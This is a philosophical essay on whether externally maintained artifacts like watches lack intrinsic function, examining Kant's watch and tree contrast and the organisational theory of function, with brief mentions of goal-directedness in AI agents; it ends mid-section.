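# The watch and the organism: do externally maintained artifacts lack intrinsic function?

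## The argument and the notions it uses

Philosophers call what a part is for its function. The function of a wheel in a mechanical watch is to turn the hands, although the wheel also ticks and wears down its pivots. Likewise, an animal's heart has the function of pumping blood, although it also thuds and adds weight to the chest. Many philosophers think that the wheel and the heart get their functions in different ways. The wheel is for turning the hands because a watchmaker wanted a device that shows the time, and because other people want to know the time. Without those people, it is hard to see why the wheel's function would be turning the hands rather than ticking. The heart's function doesn't seem to depend on what anyone wants, since hearts were for pumping blood long before anyone knew that blood circulates.

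In 1790, Immanuel Kant observed that one wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it, whereas the parts of a tree produce and sustain each other. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* notes that present-day philosophers of biology who hold an "organisational" theory of function often cite him as a forerunner. These philosophers use a similar contrast to test which things have functions of their own. Watches fail the test, and ordinary artifacts in general seem to fail it too. The same distinction now appears in writing about artificial intelligence. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) puts the ends of AI systems, such as maximising a reward or serving users, in the same category as the function of a bed, because people impose them from outside, through training, deployment and institutions.

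### Function and malfunction

A part's function is what it is for, as opposed to whatever else it happens to do. Noses hold up spectacles, but on the usual view that is not their function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists three things philosophers commonly require of a theory of biological function: citing a function should explain something, the theory should distinguish functions from accidental uses, and it should allow for malfunction.

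A part malfunctions when it has a function and fails to perform it. A heart with a leaking valve malfunctions. A pebble doesn't pump blood either, but it isn't malfunctioning, because that isn't its function. Attributing a function to a part therefore sets a standard for it, and a theory of function should explain where that standard comes from. Robert Cummins rejects this demand. In 1975 he analysed functions as contributions that parts make to some capacity of the system containing them. On his approach, a heart that has a hole in its septum and is too weak to keep up the circulation simply lacks the function of doing so. This is consistent, but it gives up the distinction between malfunctioning and lacking a function, which doctors and watch repairers rely on.

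In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) organise the problem around two questions: why is the part there, and what is it supposed to do? The first is more awkward. Saying that a heart is there because it pumps blood seems to explain a cause by its own effect, since a heart has to exist before it can pump anything.

The watchmaker thought of what the wheel would do before making it, and that thought helped bring the wheel about. The wheel is supposed to turn the hands because the maker intended it to and the owner expects it to. Since people supply both the reason the wheel exists and the standard it is supposed to meet, its function looks borrowed from them.

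If Darwin was right, nobody designed the heart, so a theory of its function has to explain without a designer why the heart is there and what standard it should meet. Mossio and colleagues explain both with a causal loop. The heart's pumping keeps the animal alive, and the living animal maintains its heart, so last week's pumping helps to explain why there is still a heart this week, and no effect has to precede its cause. The loop also supplies the standard, since an animal of that kind must have its blood pumped or cease to exist. The loop is arguably better at explaining why a heart persists than how animals first came to have hearts. Rival theorists who appeal to natural selection start from the second question.

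### Intrinsic and extrinsic function

An extrinsic function is one a thing has because it serves the ends of someone outside it, such as its maker or user. An intrinsic function is one a part has because of what it does for the system it belongs to, regardless of what any maker or user wants.

In *Organisms*, Nicholson (2013) argues against treating living things as machines, using an illustration from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which is good for the elephant. An air conditioner's pump circulates coolant. This helps the air conditioner perform well, which is good for whoever owns or sells it. In both cases the part serves the whole, but the air conditioner also serves somebody and the elephant does not. Nicholson concludes that a whole machine has a function, while in an organism only the parts do.

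He allows an exception for domestic animals and crops. A draught horse serves the farmer, but this use adds a function without removing any, and the horse's heart still pumps for the horse. The same part can therefore have an intrinsic function and also contribute to an extrinsic one, so a thing's usefulness to people is not enough to show that its parts lack functions of their own.

In metaphysics, an intrinsic property is roughly one that a thing has independently of anything outside it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, warns that "intrinsic" has a different meaning when applied to purposes. A heart's function is intrinsic in this second sense because its explanation refers to nothing outside the animal, even though the function depends on the rest of the animal and so is not intrinsic to the heart in the metaphysical sense.

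A harder problem for the definition is to explain why the wheel's contribution to the watch is not an intrinsic function, since the hands would stop without it. Organisational theorists reply that stopped hands are bad only from the point of view of someone who wants to know the time, and that the watch itself goes on existing just as well. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, make the point with a knife, whose goal is not to maintain itself, even though it would not exist if nobody had wanted to cut things. Nicholson makes it by contrasting a thermostat, which is still a thermostat when switched off, with an elephant, which has no comparable off state.

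So if "what it does for the system" is to mean anything apart from people's wishes, the part has to make a difference that matters to the system itself. The obvious candidate is a difference to the system's continued existence, though there may be others. Whether to accept this candidate matters because it leads almost directly to the argument's main premise.

### The argument

P1. A part has an intrinsic function only if it belongs to a system whose parts produce and maintain one another.

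P2. The parts of an artifact owe their production and maintenance to something outside the artifact.

C. So the parts of an artifact have no intrinsic function, only a function borrowed from makers or users.

Nicholson comes close to asserting both premises. He holds that organisms are purposive because they produce, maintain and regenerate themselves, and that machines have merely extrinsic purposiveness because outside agents assemble and repair them. Mossio and colleagues set out three conditions on having a function (C1 to C3), which are related to P1 but more exact. They do not use these conditions to argue that artifacts lack intrinsic function, and their paper does not cite Kant or the watch example. They leave artifacts for later work and expect a single account to cover both artifacts and organisms.

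As it stands, the argument has two gaps. P1 requires only that the part belong to *some* system whose parts produce and maintain one another, and P2 rules out only that the artifact itself is such a system. A watch and the people who repair it might belong to a larger system that keeps itself going. Reaching C requires either excluding this possibility or explaining why membership in the larger system would not count.

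The other gap concerns the word "borrowed". P1 and P2 could at most show that the wheel has no intrinsic function. The argument needs separate support for the claim that the wheel still has a function and gets it from people. On the reading of Kant in *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, the support is that the idea of the whole watch exists in its maker's mind and guides the making of each part. Nahas derives the functions of artifacts from the goals of agents more generally. On this account, to state a thing's function is to explain why it takes part in some goal-directed activity, by pointing to what it contributes to the agent's goal. Either account would fill the gap, but they might differ on a stone that somebody uses as a hammer, which serves a goal although no one made it with any idea in mind.

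### What "maintained from outside" can mean

The phrase "externally maintained" makes it easy to confuse three facts about a watch. Other people made it, other people repair it, and they do both for their own benefit, so their wishes determine what counts as working properly. Nicholson's comparison of organisms with machines has separate entries for production, for maintenance and repair, and for the source of norms. In each entry, the organism itself fills the role that makers or users fill for a machine. Watches and elephants differ in all three respects, so comparing them can't show which of the three facts disqualifies a watch from having intrinsic function. That requires cases in which only some of the facts hold.

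Nicholson considers a living cell that synthetic biologists might one day build from scratch. Once built, it would produce and repair its own parts, and he holds that it would act on its own behalf like any other cell. If he is right, being made by others does not rule out intrinsic function. He does not argue for his view at length, but it fits P1 well, since P1 concerns what the parts of a system do for one another, not who first put them together.

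Being kept for the benefit of others does not rule out intrinsic function either, as the draught horse shows. Reading "maintained from outside" in P2 as "kept for the benefit of others" would also mean assuming much of what the argument is meant to prove, because P2 would then come close to the claim that the functions of artifacts are extrinsic.

The remaining reading is upkeep by others, where upkeep means repairing, replacing and renewing the parts of a thing that already exists. This is the most natural reading, but it does not fit every artifact. According to Nicholson, a machine needs an external agent to decide when components require repair or replacement, and to do the work. But Mossio and colleagues suggest in a note that although a self-maintaining organisation produces artifacts, they do not depend on it for their ongoing maintenance. Nicholson's description suits a watch in daily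 use, which somebody needs to clean and oil, while the note's suits a hammer in a drawer, which will last for decades with no upkeep.

Neither the watch nor the hammer, then, renews its own parts. This is different from depending on others for repair. Other people keep a patient in intensive care alive, but most of the patient's body still renews itself. P2 is safest read as the claim that artifacts do not renew their own parts. If it means that people maintain artifacts, it is false of the hammer, and it raises the question of why the same kind of help does not count against intrinsic function in the patient.

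### Rejecting P1 and rejecting P2

The two premises are different kinds of claim, and a person can reject either while accepting the other. P1 is about what functions are. Its critics include defenders of the selected-effects account, which holds that a part's function is the effect for which earlier parts of its kind were selected. These critics can accept all of P2's claims about watches. The dispute over P1 is about which theory best meets the demands to provide explanations, exclude accidents and allow for malfunction, and no discovery about machines would settle it.

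P2 is a claim about how artifacts work, and engineers could build artifacts for which it is false. Recent statements are more cautious on this point than Nicholson's. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the general theory of agency, restricts itself to "presently conventional human-made machines" and describes their repair and goals as predominantly, not wholly, anchored outside them. Someone who thinks P2 is already false of a particular machine can still accept P1.

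Rejecting a premise does not establish the opposite of C, however. P1 states a necessary condition, so a machine that met it might still lack intrinsic functions for some other reason. Mossio and colleagues give the example of a candle flame, which maintains itself by keeping up the temperature, vaporising the wax and drawing in the oxygen that combustion needs. They ascribe no functions to its components, because the flame does not generate distinct structures that contribute in different ways. Likewise, someone who rejects P1 still needs a theory on which the wheel's function is intrinsic, and without one the question remains open.

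### The functions and goals that artifacts do have

C is compatible with artifacts having functions. Nicholson says that the parts of machines have them, and Mossio and Bich allow that artifacts may count as teleological (directed at an end), though in a different sense from organisms. A watch wheel with a missing tooth really is defective, and this is not a matter of taste, even though the standard it fails to meet comes from people.

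C also does not imply that machines cannot behave in goal-directed ways. A thermostat corrects departures from a set temperature, and a homing torpedo turns when its target turns. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, in a founding paper of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), treated purpose as nothing more than this kind of behaviour, in both animals and machines. If they were right, there would be little difference between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose.

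Nicholson answers that similar behaviour can have very different causes, and gives the example of the mechanical duck that Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited in the eighteenth century. The duck swallowed grain and later excreted, but an examination after Vaucanson's death showed that the excrement had been loaded beforehand. The example is slightly unfair, because the duck was a fake, whereas a thermostat does regulate the temperature. Nicholson's better reason is that regulating the temperature does nothing to preserve the thermostat. Nahas objects to the cyberneticists because a goal has to be the goal of some agent, and feedback alone does not supply an agent.

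Researchers who study goals in AI systems mostly work on the behavioural question. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of an agent in grid environments. The researchers alter the grid while keeping the task equally hard, to see whether the agent's behaviour stays the same, and they set tasks with several goals. They also probe the model's internal representations, partly because behaviour is ambiguous, since an agent that keeps failing may be pursuing the goal but unable to reach it. A defender of C can accept that such evidence can show that an AI system pursues goals, because the argument from P1 and P2 concerns how the system's parts come to exist and what keeps them in existence. Two agents could make identical moves on every grid and still differ completely in that respect.

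## Kant's contrast between the watch and the tree

Kant's *Critique of Judgement* contains the classic discussion of how a thing's parts come to exist and what keeps them in existence. In the second half of the book, Kant asks whether anything in nature exists for a purpose and what justifies people in saying so. The tree and the watch both appear in sections 63 to 66, which fill about fourteen pages of J. H. Bernard's translation, *Kant's Critique of Judgement* (1914). In these sections, Kant tries to say what a natural thing would have to be like for its parts to exist for a purpose. Present-day theorists of function ask a slightly different question, which things actually have functions, and this difference affects how much of his account they can use.

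### Sand and pine trees

Pine trees grow best in sandy soil. When the sea withdrew from parts of northern Europe long ago, it left wide tracts of sand, and pine forests grew on them. Kant sees no reason to think the sea left the sand for the sake of the pines, because the sea's movements fully explain the sand, whether or not pines grow on it. He calls one thing's usefulness to another external, or relative, purposiveness. This usefulness could show that the sand was there for the pines only if the pines were a purpose of nature, which we cannot discover by observing nature.

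His other examples come from the far north. Snow protects the crops from frost and lets people travel by sleigh, reindeer live on moss they dig from under the snow, and the sea carries in driftwood from warmer countries. All this suits the inhabitants, but it doesn't show that any of it exists for them, since it is hard to see why people have to live there at all. Kant suspects that only quarrels with other people could have driven them so far north.

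According to Kreines (2005), in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*, the principle behind these examples concerns explanation. To say that the sand is for the pines implies that its benefit to them helps explain why the sand is there. The sand does benefit the pines, but that doesn't help explain its presence.

A watch spring differs from the sand because its usefulness explains its presence, even though its function is extrinsic. Kreines points out that someone could have made the spring to do almost anything, such as squeak or break when wound, so explaining why a spring with just these properties is in the watch requires mentioning what it does there. Kant's external purposiveness is therefore not the same notion as extrinsic function, and the watch and the sand fail to be natural purposes for different reasons.

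### Three ways in which a tree produces itself

Kant next considers a traveller who finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of an apparently uninhabited country. The odds against the wind, the sea or passing animals producing such a figure seem overwhelming, so the traveller concludes that somebody with the idea of a hexagon must have drawn it. The hexagon is therefore a purpose, in Kant's sense of something whose existence depends on a prior concept of it, but it is a product of art.

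To be a purpose, a natural thing must also be, as Kant provisionally puts it, "both cause and effect of itself". He explains this with a tree, which produces itself in three ways.

The first is reproduction. A tree produces another tree of the same species, so the species is continually both the producer and the product.

The second is growth. A tree takes in matter from outside, turns it into a special material that nothing outside the tree supplies, and builds itself out of that, whereas a heap of sand gets bigger only by having more sand added. Kant admits that the raw ingredients come from elsewhere, so the tree's independence is limited. He adds that human art is infinitely far from reconstructing plant matter out of its separated elements. Although chemists still can't make a tree, they have been making organic compounds since the nineteenth century, so this remark is dated.

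The third way concerns the parts, each of which depends on the others for its maintenance. Kant begins with grafting. A bud from one tree, set into a twig of another, grows into a plant of its own kind on the foreign stock. One may therefore think of every twig and leaf on an ordinary tree as a separate little tree, grafted onto the big one and living on it as a parasite. But the leaves, which are products of the tree, also support it. A tree that is repeatedly stripped of its leaves dies, because the growth of the stem depends on what the leaves do. Kant needs both examples to show that a part can form new structure for itself but can't do so for long without the other parts.

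Kant then mentions two more abilities of plants. When a plant loses a part that neighbouring parts need, the remaining parts make up for the loss. When something goes wrong during growth, some parts may form in a new way to keep the plant alive. Kant counts these abilities among the most wonderful properties of organised creatures, but says he is mentioning them only in passing.

### The two conditions and the watch

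In section 65 Kant calls his formula about cause and effect inexact and replaces it with two conditions on a natural purpose. First, the existence and form of the parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole. Second, the parts must combine into a whole by being cause and effect of one another's form.

A watch meets the first condition. Nobody would have cut a wheel of that exact size and number of teeth except to fit a watch of a certain design. The whole watch did not exist when the wheel was cut, so it could affect the wheel only through the watchmaker's idea of it, much as the prospect of rent can lead somebody to build a house. Hannah Ginsborg explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* that the first condition applies to purposes of any kind, but the second applies only to natural purposes.

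The second condition excludes things made to a design, such as watches. If an idea of the whole had caused the parts, Kant says, the thing would be a product of art. In a natural purpose, the parts must produce one another, and the observer uses the idea of the whole to understand how they fit together.

Kant requires each part of an organism to be an organ that produces the other parts, as they produce it. It is not enough for a part to exist for the sake of the others, because an artificial tool could do that too. Kant explicitly says "not enough" in the German, but Bernard's English translation omits the phrase.

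In a watch, one wheel moves another but does not produce it. Kant goes on to list what else a watch does not do:

- No wheel makes other wheels.
- Still less does a watch make other watches, by taking foreign material and organising it.
- A watch does not replace parts that someone has removed.
- It does not make good a defect in its original construction.
- It does not repair itself when it goes wrong.

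Kant says that people can expect all of this from organised nature. The list largely matches what he has said about the tree, and in one place the match is clearer in the German than in the English. Bernard's translation has the organism make good an original lack "by the addition of the missing parts", but Kant's phrase means that the remaining parts help make up for the lack, as he has described in plants.

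### Why the watch fails

Kant introduces the items on this list with "hence", as consequences of something he has already established. That order of reasoning counts against reading the list as a set of tests, with self-repair as the last. If it were a set of tests, a watch that mended itself would be closer to being a natural purpose.

In Bernard's translation, the watch's inability to reproduce or repair itself seems to follow from the fact that the cause that produced its parts lies outside it, in a being who acts on ideas. But Kant's German uses the word *daher* ("hence" or "that is why") three times in the passage, and Bernard omits the first. With it restored, the argument begins with the fact that no wheel is the cause that produces another, and no part exists by means of another. Hence the producing cause lies outside the material of the watch. Hence one wheel does not make another,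 nor one watch another watch. Hence a watch does not replace its lost parts, compensate for its defects or repair itself. Kant therefore infers the external maker from the fact that the parts do not produce one another.

Two other passages support this reading. Just before he turns to the watch, Kant describes a product whose parts are organs that produce each other, and says that it counts as a natural purpose "only then and for that reason" (*nur dann und darum*). When he discusses the tree, he treats recovery from injury as an aside, which would be odd if self-repair were the criterion.

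Kant's passage is not a tidy deduction, because he claims that wheels do not produce wheels both near the beginning and among the conclusions. He also infers that the watch does not repair itself from the fact that its maker is outside it. This inference is doubtful if he means only that someone else made the watch, because a clever enough maker might build a watch that could mend itself. It is safer if he means that the brass never has the power to form wheels, whoever made the watch. His wording favours this reading, since he says that the producing cause is not contained in the nature of this material.

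On this reading, a watch fails Kant's second condition because its parts cannot produce one another, and its inability to repair itself is a symptom of this. The distinction between production and repair is not perfectly sharp, because a tree that renews its leaves every spring is doing much the same as one that replaces leaves lost in a storm. Still, the condition requires that parts continually produce one another, and repairing damage is one sign that they do.

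Kant also never mentions anyone repairing the watch, and the watchmaker appears only as its maker. These sections do not support the idea that a watch lacks purposes of its own *because* people clean and mend it. They fit much better with the weaker reading of P2, on which artifacts lack such purposes because they do not renew their own parts.

### Moving power and formative power

Kant sums up the contrast by saying that a machine has only moving power, whereas an organised being also has formative power. Moving power lets one wheel pass motion to another wheel that already has its shape. Formative power gives shape and organisation to material that had neither, as when a tree turns water and carbon dioxide into wood, which then helps form more wood. Nunez writes in *Kant on Vital Forces and The Analogy with Life* that it is as if the watch and its parts were themselves the watchmaker.

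Kant tries two comparisons to explain this power and is satisfied with neither. Comparing nature to an artist leaves out far too much, because an artist stands outside the work, while an organism organises itself. Comparing it to life is closer, but only if one can say what life is, and Kant sets strict conditions for life. Nunez explains that for Kant a living being acts on its own representations, above all its desires, and that matter as such is inert and has no representations. Matter that was alive in its own right would therefore be a contradiction.

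The alternative is to add a soul to the matter. If the soul uses the body as a rider uses a horse, the body's organisation already exists and the soul does not explain it. If the soul instead builds the body, the body is no longer a product of material nature, but the task was to explain how material nature could produce it. Kant concludes that, strictly speaking, the organisation of nature is not analogous to any causality known to us.

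Nunez thinks the comparison with the soul still helps a little, since a soul directs the parts of a body towards its ends roughly as formative power directs the parts of an organism towards maintaining the whole. But he distinguishes formative power from the vital forces that some of Kant's contemporaries believed in, such as the "formative drive" of the naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach. They modelled these forces on Newton's and meant them to explain why living things behave as they do. Kant's formative power seems closer to a name for what needs explaining than to a quantity that trees contain and watches lack.

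### A guide for judgement

At the end of section 65, Kant says that the concept of a natural purpose is regulative, not constitutive. People can use it to guide their investigations of organisms and their reflections on them, but it doesn't add to their knowledge of what organisms are, as a constitutive concept would. So Kant isn't using the two conditions to define organisms and then observing that trees fit the definition, though it can look that way.

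The guidance is a maxim in section 66, that every part of an organised product of nature is both end and means, and nothing in it is in vain. Kant says that people who dissect plants and animals can't do without this maxim, any more than physicists can do without the principle that nothing happens by chance. Anatomists must also apply it to the whole animal. The skin, hair and bones may form according to purely mechanical laws, but the anatomist must still regard whatever gathers the material, shapes it and puts it in the right place as working towards an end. Yet Kant allows in the same section that these purposes may exist only in the mind of the person judging, and not in the causes at work.

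The tree seems a good example, but Kant is cautious about it because, Kreines argues, the two conditions are in tension. A heart has to exist before it can pump anything, so a part's role can explain how the part originally came to be there only through a prior concept of the whole, such as the watchmaker has. The first condition therefore requires a concept. But the second rules out a concept that works from outside, and matter has no concepts of its own. So nobody could ever know that anything in the material world met both conditions.

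This doesn't prove that trees are not natural purposes. On Kreines's reading, Kant leaves open the bare possibility that something beyond space and time underlies nature and organises it from within, though he thinks that nobody could know this or even properly understand it. Kant also leaves open whether organisms arise by mere mechanism. He does say in section 75 that there will never be a Newton who can make even a blade of grass comprehensible without appeal to intention, but Kreines notes that this remark is about what human beings can grasp, and that in the next sentence Kant declines to rule out a mechanical origin.

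The concept is still useful to science. In Kreines's example, explorers find a strange device and mistake it for a natural kind of thing. They might record its behaviour as a law of nature and look no further. If they thought somebody had made it for a purpose, they would take it apart to learn what each piece contributed. Thinking of organisms as purposes similarly leads biologists to look inside them and, if all goes well, find more mechanism.

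### What interpreters disagree about

Kreines's reading is controversial because many interpreters think the two conditions can be reconciled. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ginsborg describes the problem as how anyone can regard the same object both as a purpose, and so as designed, and as natural, and so as not designed. Saying that people regard it only *as if* it were designed doesn't help much, since this leaves open in what respect an undesigned thing resembles a designed one.

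On Ginsborg's own account, to call something purposive is to say that it is subject to a standard. A tree can be as it ought to be, or fail to be, even if nobody designed it to meet that standard. Kreines objects to every proposal of this kind. If the parts need not be present because of their roles, he argues, nothing distinguishes them from the sand that happens to suit the pines. He imagines a hexagon in the sand, formed by an extraordinary coincidence, with slightly unequal sides. It may look exactly like a botched drawing, but it would be strange to say that its sides are defective or ought to be equal. The example is most effective against interpreters who think that the appearance of design is enough. Ginsborg requires more than appearances, and the difficulty for her is to explain what, other than a designer, makes the standard apply to the tree.

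Claus Beisbart, whose view the entry also describes, thinks standards are unnecessary here. In his view, an organism resembles an artifact in the relevant way simply because its parts, and the whole, produce its parts. This reading would depend mostly on the second condition, and it is perhaps the easiest of these readings to turn into a claim about biology.

Scholars also disagree about why organisms call for talk of purposes at all. Peter McLaughlin, Henry Allison and Paul Guyer say the reason is that organisms, unlike machines, produce and maintain themselves. Ginsborg replies that this can't be the reason, since a clock needs explaining in terms of purposes just as much as a tree does. The structure of section 65 seems to favour Ginsborg, and Kreines agrees on this point. The first condition, which the watch meets, brings in purpose, and the second only makes that purpose natural.

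The philosopher Philippe Huneman calls the first condition a criterion of design and the second a criterion of epigenesis. Epigenesis was the eighteenth-century theory that an embryo forms new structures as it develops. The opposing theory held that the embryo unfolds from a complete miniature. Kant accepted epigenesis, though he denied that living things could develop out of lifeless matter. A watch meets Huneman's criterion of design but not his criterion of epigenesis.

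### Looking for a factual test in Kant

Kant provides about half of a factual test. His second condition, that the parts of a thing produce one another, can be checked by observation. Kant has no doubt that a tree dies if it keeps losing its leaves, or that wheels cannot make other wheels. The second condition therefore gives a factual way to tell trees from watches, which fail it.

The other half would be the claim that when a thing passes, its parts really are there for something, but Kant does not say he knows this. He is sure that a watch is not a natural purpose, but he does not claim to know that a tree is one. P1 is close to his second condition, with "intrinsic function" in place of "natural purpose". But anyone who says that hearts and leaves do in fact have intrinsic functions goes beyond Kant and needs a separate reason. According to Ginsborg's entry, John Zammito has argued forcefully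 that Kant's theory has no bearing on present-day debates about function, and Kant certainly knew nothing of natural selection.

Kreines describes two ways to go beyond Kant, each of which gives something up. Defenders of the selected-effects account look beyond the individual organism and its parts, and say that this heart is here because of what earlier hearts did. Cummins drops the requirement that a function explain why a part is present. Kreines thinks that both options have drawbacks. Selection histories often don't settle exactly what a part is for. A frog's eye, for example, might be for detecting flies or for detecting food, and the frog's ancestry fits both descriptions. On Cummins's approach, even the sand could have the function of supporting the pines, if somebody took an interest in the forest.

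Another option, which Mossio and colleagues take with their causal loop, is to require only that what a part does helps explain why it is *still* there. Kant's tree fits this well, since last summer's leaves fed the stem, and the stem put out this summer's leaves. The drawback this time is that the account leaves out the tree's origin, which on Kreines's reading was what called for a concept.

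## The organisational account of function and where the watch fails it

A part's effects can help explain why the part is still there only if it belongs to something that maintains itself. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues started with simple cases from physics and added conditions until only living things were known to meet them.

### Systems that maintain themselves

Unlike a stone, a whirlwind or a flame lasts only while energy and matter flow through it. Physicists describe such systems as far from thermodynamic equilibrium. Some of them settle into an ordered pattern by themselves. When a layer of liquid is heated from below, the heat at first passes through without producing a visible pattern. Once the bottom is hot enough, the liquid suddenly divides into hexagonal cells, and billions of molecules circulate together in each one. The moving molecules form the cell, which in turn determines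 the direction in which they circulate.

A candle flame does more to keep itself going, since it maintains its own heat and its supply of wax vapour and oxygen. It is therefore one of the causes of its own persistence. But it did not light itself, and it needs wax, air and gravity, which makes hot air rise and draw in fresh air. Mossio and colleagues add in a note that self-maintenance has nothing to do with independence from the surroundings. A system maintains itself relative to a given environment by influencing some of the conditions it depends on.

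In 2009 they called the flame's circle of causes "closure". Mossio's later papers reserve that word for a stricter relation that flames lack, so it is clearer to say that a flame maintains itself.

### How existence might set a standard

A flame has a simpler version of the causal loop that explains why an animal still has a heart. Its burning gives off the heat that keeps the wax vapour burning. Mossio and colleagues regard even this simple loop as a minimal kind of purpose.

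Mossio and Bich think that self-maintenance also brings a standard with it, as the heart's loop does. On their account, the conditions for a self-maintaining system's existence are the norms of its activity, and its goals are the states in which it can go on existing. Cyberneticists had instead defined a goal as whatever range a system corrects itself towards. Mossio and Bich object that this definition does not distinguish a range chosen by a designer from one outside which the system would perish. A thermostat set to 20 degrees and an animal that dies if it gets too cold would have goals in the same sense.

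The step from existence to norms is easy to doubt. "The flame must stay hot or it will go out" may state a mere condition, like "water must reach 100 degrees or it will not boil". Nobody thinks a flame does anything wrong by going out. Mossio and colleagues can reply that the flame's existence depends on the effects of its own activity, so its activity makes a difference to the flame itself, and that this isn't true of water coming to the boil. The difference is real, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that going out is bad for a flame.

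Some theorists accept the causal circle without concluding that organisms have purposes. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing, systems. According to Mossio and Bich, they also insisted that such systems have no goals. Mossio and Bich think denying goals hides how organisms differ from everything else in nature. The two sides seem to agree about what cells do and disagree about whether it amounts to having a purpose.

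The doubt threatens the argument about watches less than it might seem. P1 states only a necessary condition, so someone who thinks that self-maintenance is never enough for purpose can accept P1 and conclude that neither wheels nor hearts have intrinsic functions. That conclusion would, however, remove the contrast between the watch and the organism.

### Why the parts of a flame have no functions

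A flame lacks differentiation, the making of distinct structures with different jobs. It contains many kinds of molecule, but they all contribute to a single pattern, the flame itself. A thought experiment in one of the paper's notes describes a molecule that speeds up the production of copies of itself. However complicated the molecule is, a collection of them contributes to its own maintenance only by making more copies. But some of the copies might start making another kind of molecule, which forms a membrane around the collection and keeps the raw materials concentrated. The system would then have two structures that do different jobs, and it would be possible to say what each is for. The idea seems to be that functions involve a division of labour.

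However, differentiation doesn't exclude everything it should. The philosopher Michael Ruse offered the water cycle as a counterexample to the view that circular causation is enough for function. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and water from the sea forms clouds, but filling rivers is not the function of rain. Mossio and colleagues answer that the cycle may maintain itself but is not differentiated. Their answer is not very convincing, because clouds and rivers look like distinct structures and certainly do different things. The later version of the theory handles the case better.

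### The three conditions

Mossio and colleagues combine these ideas into a definition. A type of part has a function in a system if and only if:

- C1. The part contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
- C2. That organisation exerts constraints under which the system produces and maintains the part.
- C3. The system is differentiated.

A part can satisfy C1 even if the system would survive without it. Blind people survive, but eyes still have a function in sighted people because their way of finding food and moving about depends on sight. If they lose their sight, they have to maintain themselves in another way. A person whose blood stops circulating has no other way, so the heart's contribution is indispensable as well as functional.

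C2 separates functional parts from things that are merely useful. An animal needs oxygen, food and even gravity, but it does not produce them. Mossio and colleagues allow that we can say what oxygen is *for* in an animal, but we cannot say that it exists because of what it does there. Kant's sandy soil seems to be a similar case, since it helps the pines grow but the pines did not make it.

The definition has to allow for malfunctioning parts, which according to Mossio and colleagues satisfy C2 and C3 but fail C1. If it applied to individual hearts, a heart that had stopped pumping would have no function and so could not be malfunctioning, which was the difficulty with Cummins's theory. The definition avoids this by applying to *types* of part in *classes* of system. Hearts help to maintain animals of a certain class, and that sets the standard for the stopped heart too. The standard then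 depends partly on which other animals belong to the same class, and not only on the individual animal. Mossio and colleagues group systems by how they are organised, and they admit that the grouping depends partly on context.

Reproductive organs are another hard case. They clearly have a function, but they contribute nothing to keeping the animal alive. Mossio and colleagues accept that such organs have no function for the individual. They suggest the organs have one in a larger system of successive generations, which produces individuals and continues through them. They say a proper theory of such systems had yet to be worked out. Kant did not treat reproduction as a special case, since producing another tree was the first of the ways in which his tree produced itself.

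### Applying the conditions to a watch

The table applies the conditions to four cases. Mossio and colleagues discuss the first three themselves, but not the watch.

| Case | C1: helps maintain the system | C2: the system produces and maintains it | C3: the system is differentiated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart in an animal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has a function |
| Oxygen in an animal | Yes | No | Yes | Useful, but not functional |
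| Combustion in a candle flame | Yes | Yes | No | No function |
| Wheel in a watch | No, though it helps keep the watch running | No | No | No function of its own |

The wheel fails C1 less clearly than it seems to. Its turning does nothing to preserve the brass, but one might take the system to be the running of the watch, which is more like a flame. In a mechanical watch, each swing of the balance wheel releases a toothed wheel, which advances a little and pushes the balance, keeping it swinging. So as long as the mainspring is wound, the ticking helps to keep itself going, and the wheels contribute to it.

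C2 still excludes the wheel, because the watch's ticking does not produce its wheels. The watch also fails C3, even though it has dozens of parts with different shapes and jobs, because differentiation requires a system to make its different structures itself, and a watch makes none. C2 therefore disqualifies the watch most clearly, and it is close to Kant's remark that one wheel moves another without producing it.

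### What a constraint is

The 2009 definition is rather vague about what it means for an organisation to exert constraints on its parts. Later papers made the theory more exact. In *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) described the distinctive causal powers of organisms as powers that their parts exert as constraints. Montévil and Mossio (2015) then gave formal definitions in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*.

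They start from a process in which one thing, A, becomes another, B. Something else, which can be called K, is a constraint on this process at a timescale τ if it meets two requirements:

1. K makes a difference to how A becomes B at that timescale.
2. The features of K that make the difference stay unchanged by the process at that timescale.

Blood vessels are a constraint on the movement of oxygen. They bring it close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse through the body. Their layout is the same after the blood has circulated as it was before, so they also meet the second requirement. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, is a constraint on that reaction. It binds to the reacting molecules and then returns to its original state.

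The timescale is essential to the definition. An enzyme is altered while it is bound to other molecules, and it decays over longer periods. Blood vessels grow and change over months. A membrane or an enzyme is a constraint only in relation to some process and some period; *A Matter of Time* says that it is not one "merely by existing".

The heart looks like an exception because it seems to give energy to the blood, and a constraint should not use itself up. Montévil and Mossio reply that the energy comes from chemical stores in the muscle cells, which each beat depletes. The constraint is the heart's architecture, including its muscle fibres, chambers and the pathways that conduct its electrical signals. It directs the energy's release and is practically the same after the beat.

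On this definition, a watch has many constraints. One is the escapement, which includes the toothed wheel that the balance releases. Without it, the mainspring would unwind in a rush. The escapement makes the spring unwind in small, regular steps over a day or more, and is itself almost unchanged afterwards. It wears down over years, but an enzyme decays much sooner. Watches and organisms therefore both have constraints, but they differ in where those constraints come from.

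### When one constraint depends on another

Constraints wear out or decay, so they last only if something repairs or replaces them. In Montévil and Mossio's sense, one constraint depends on a second if the second constrains a process that produces the features that make the first a constraint. The two may work at different timescales.

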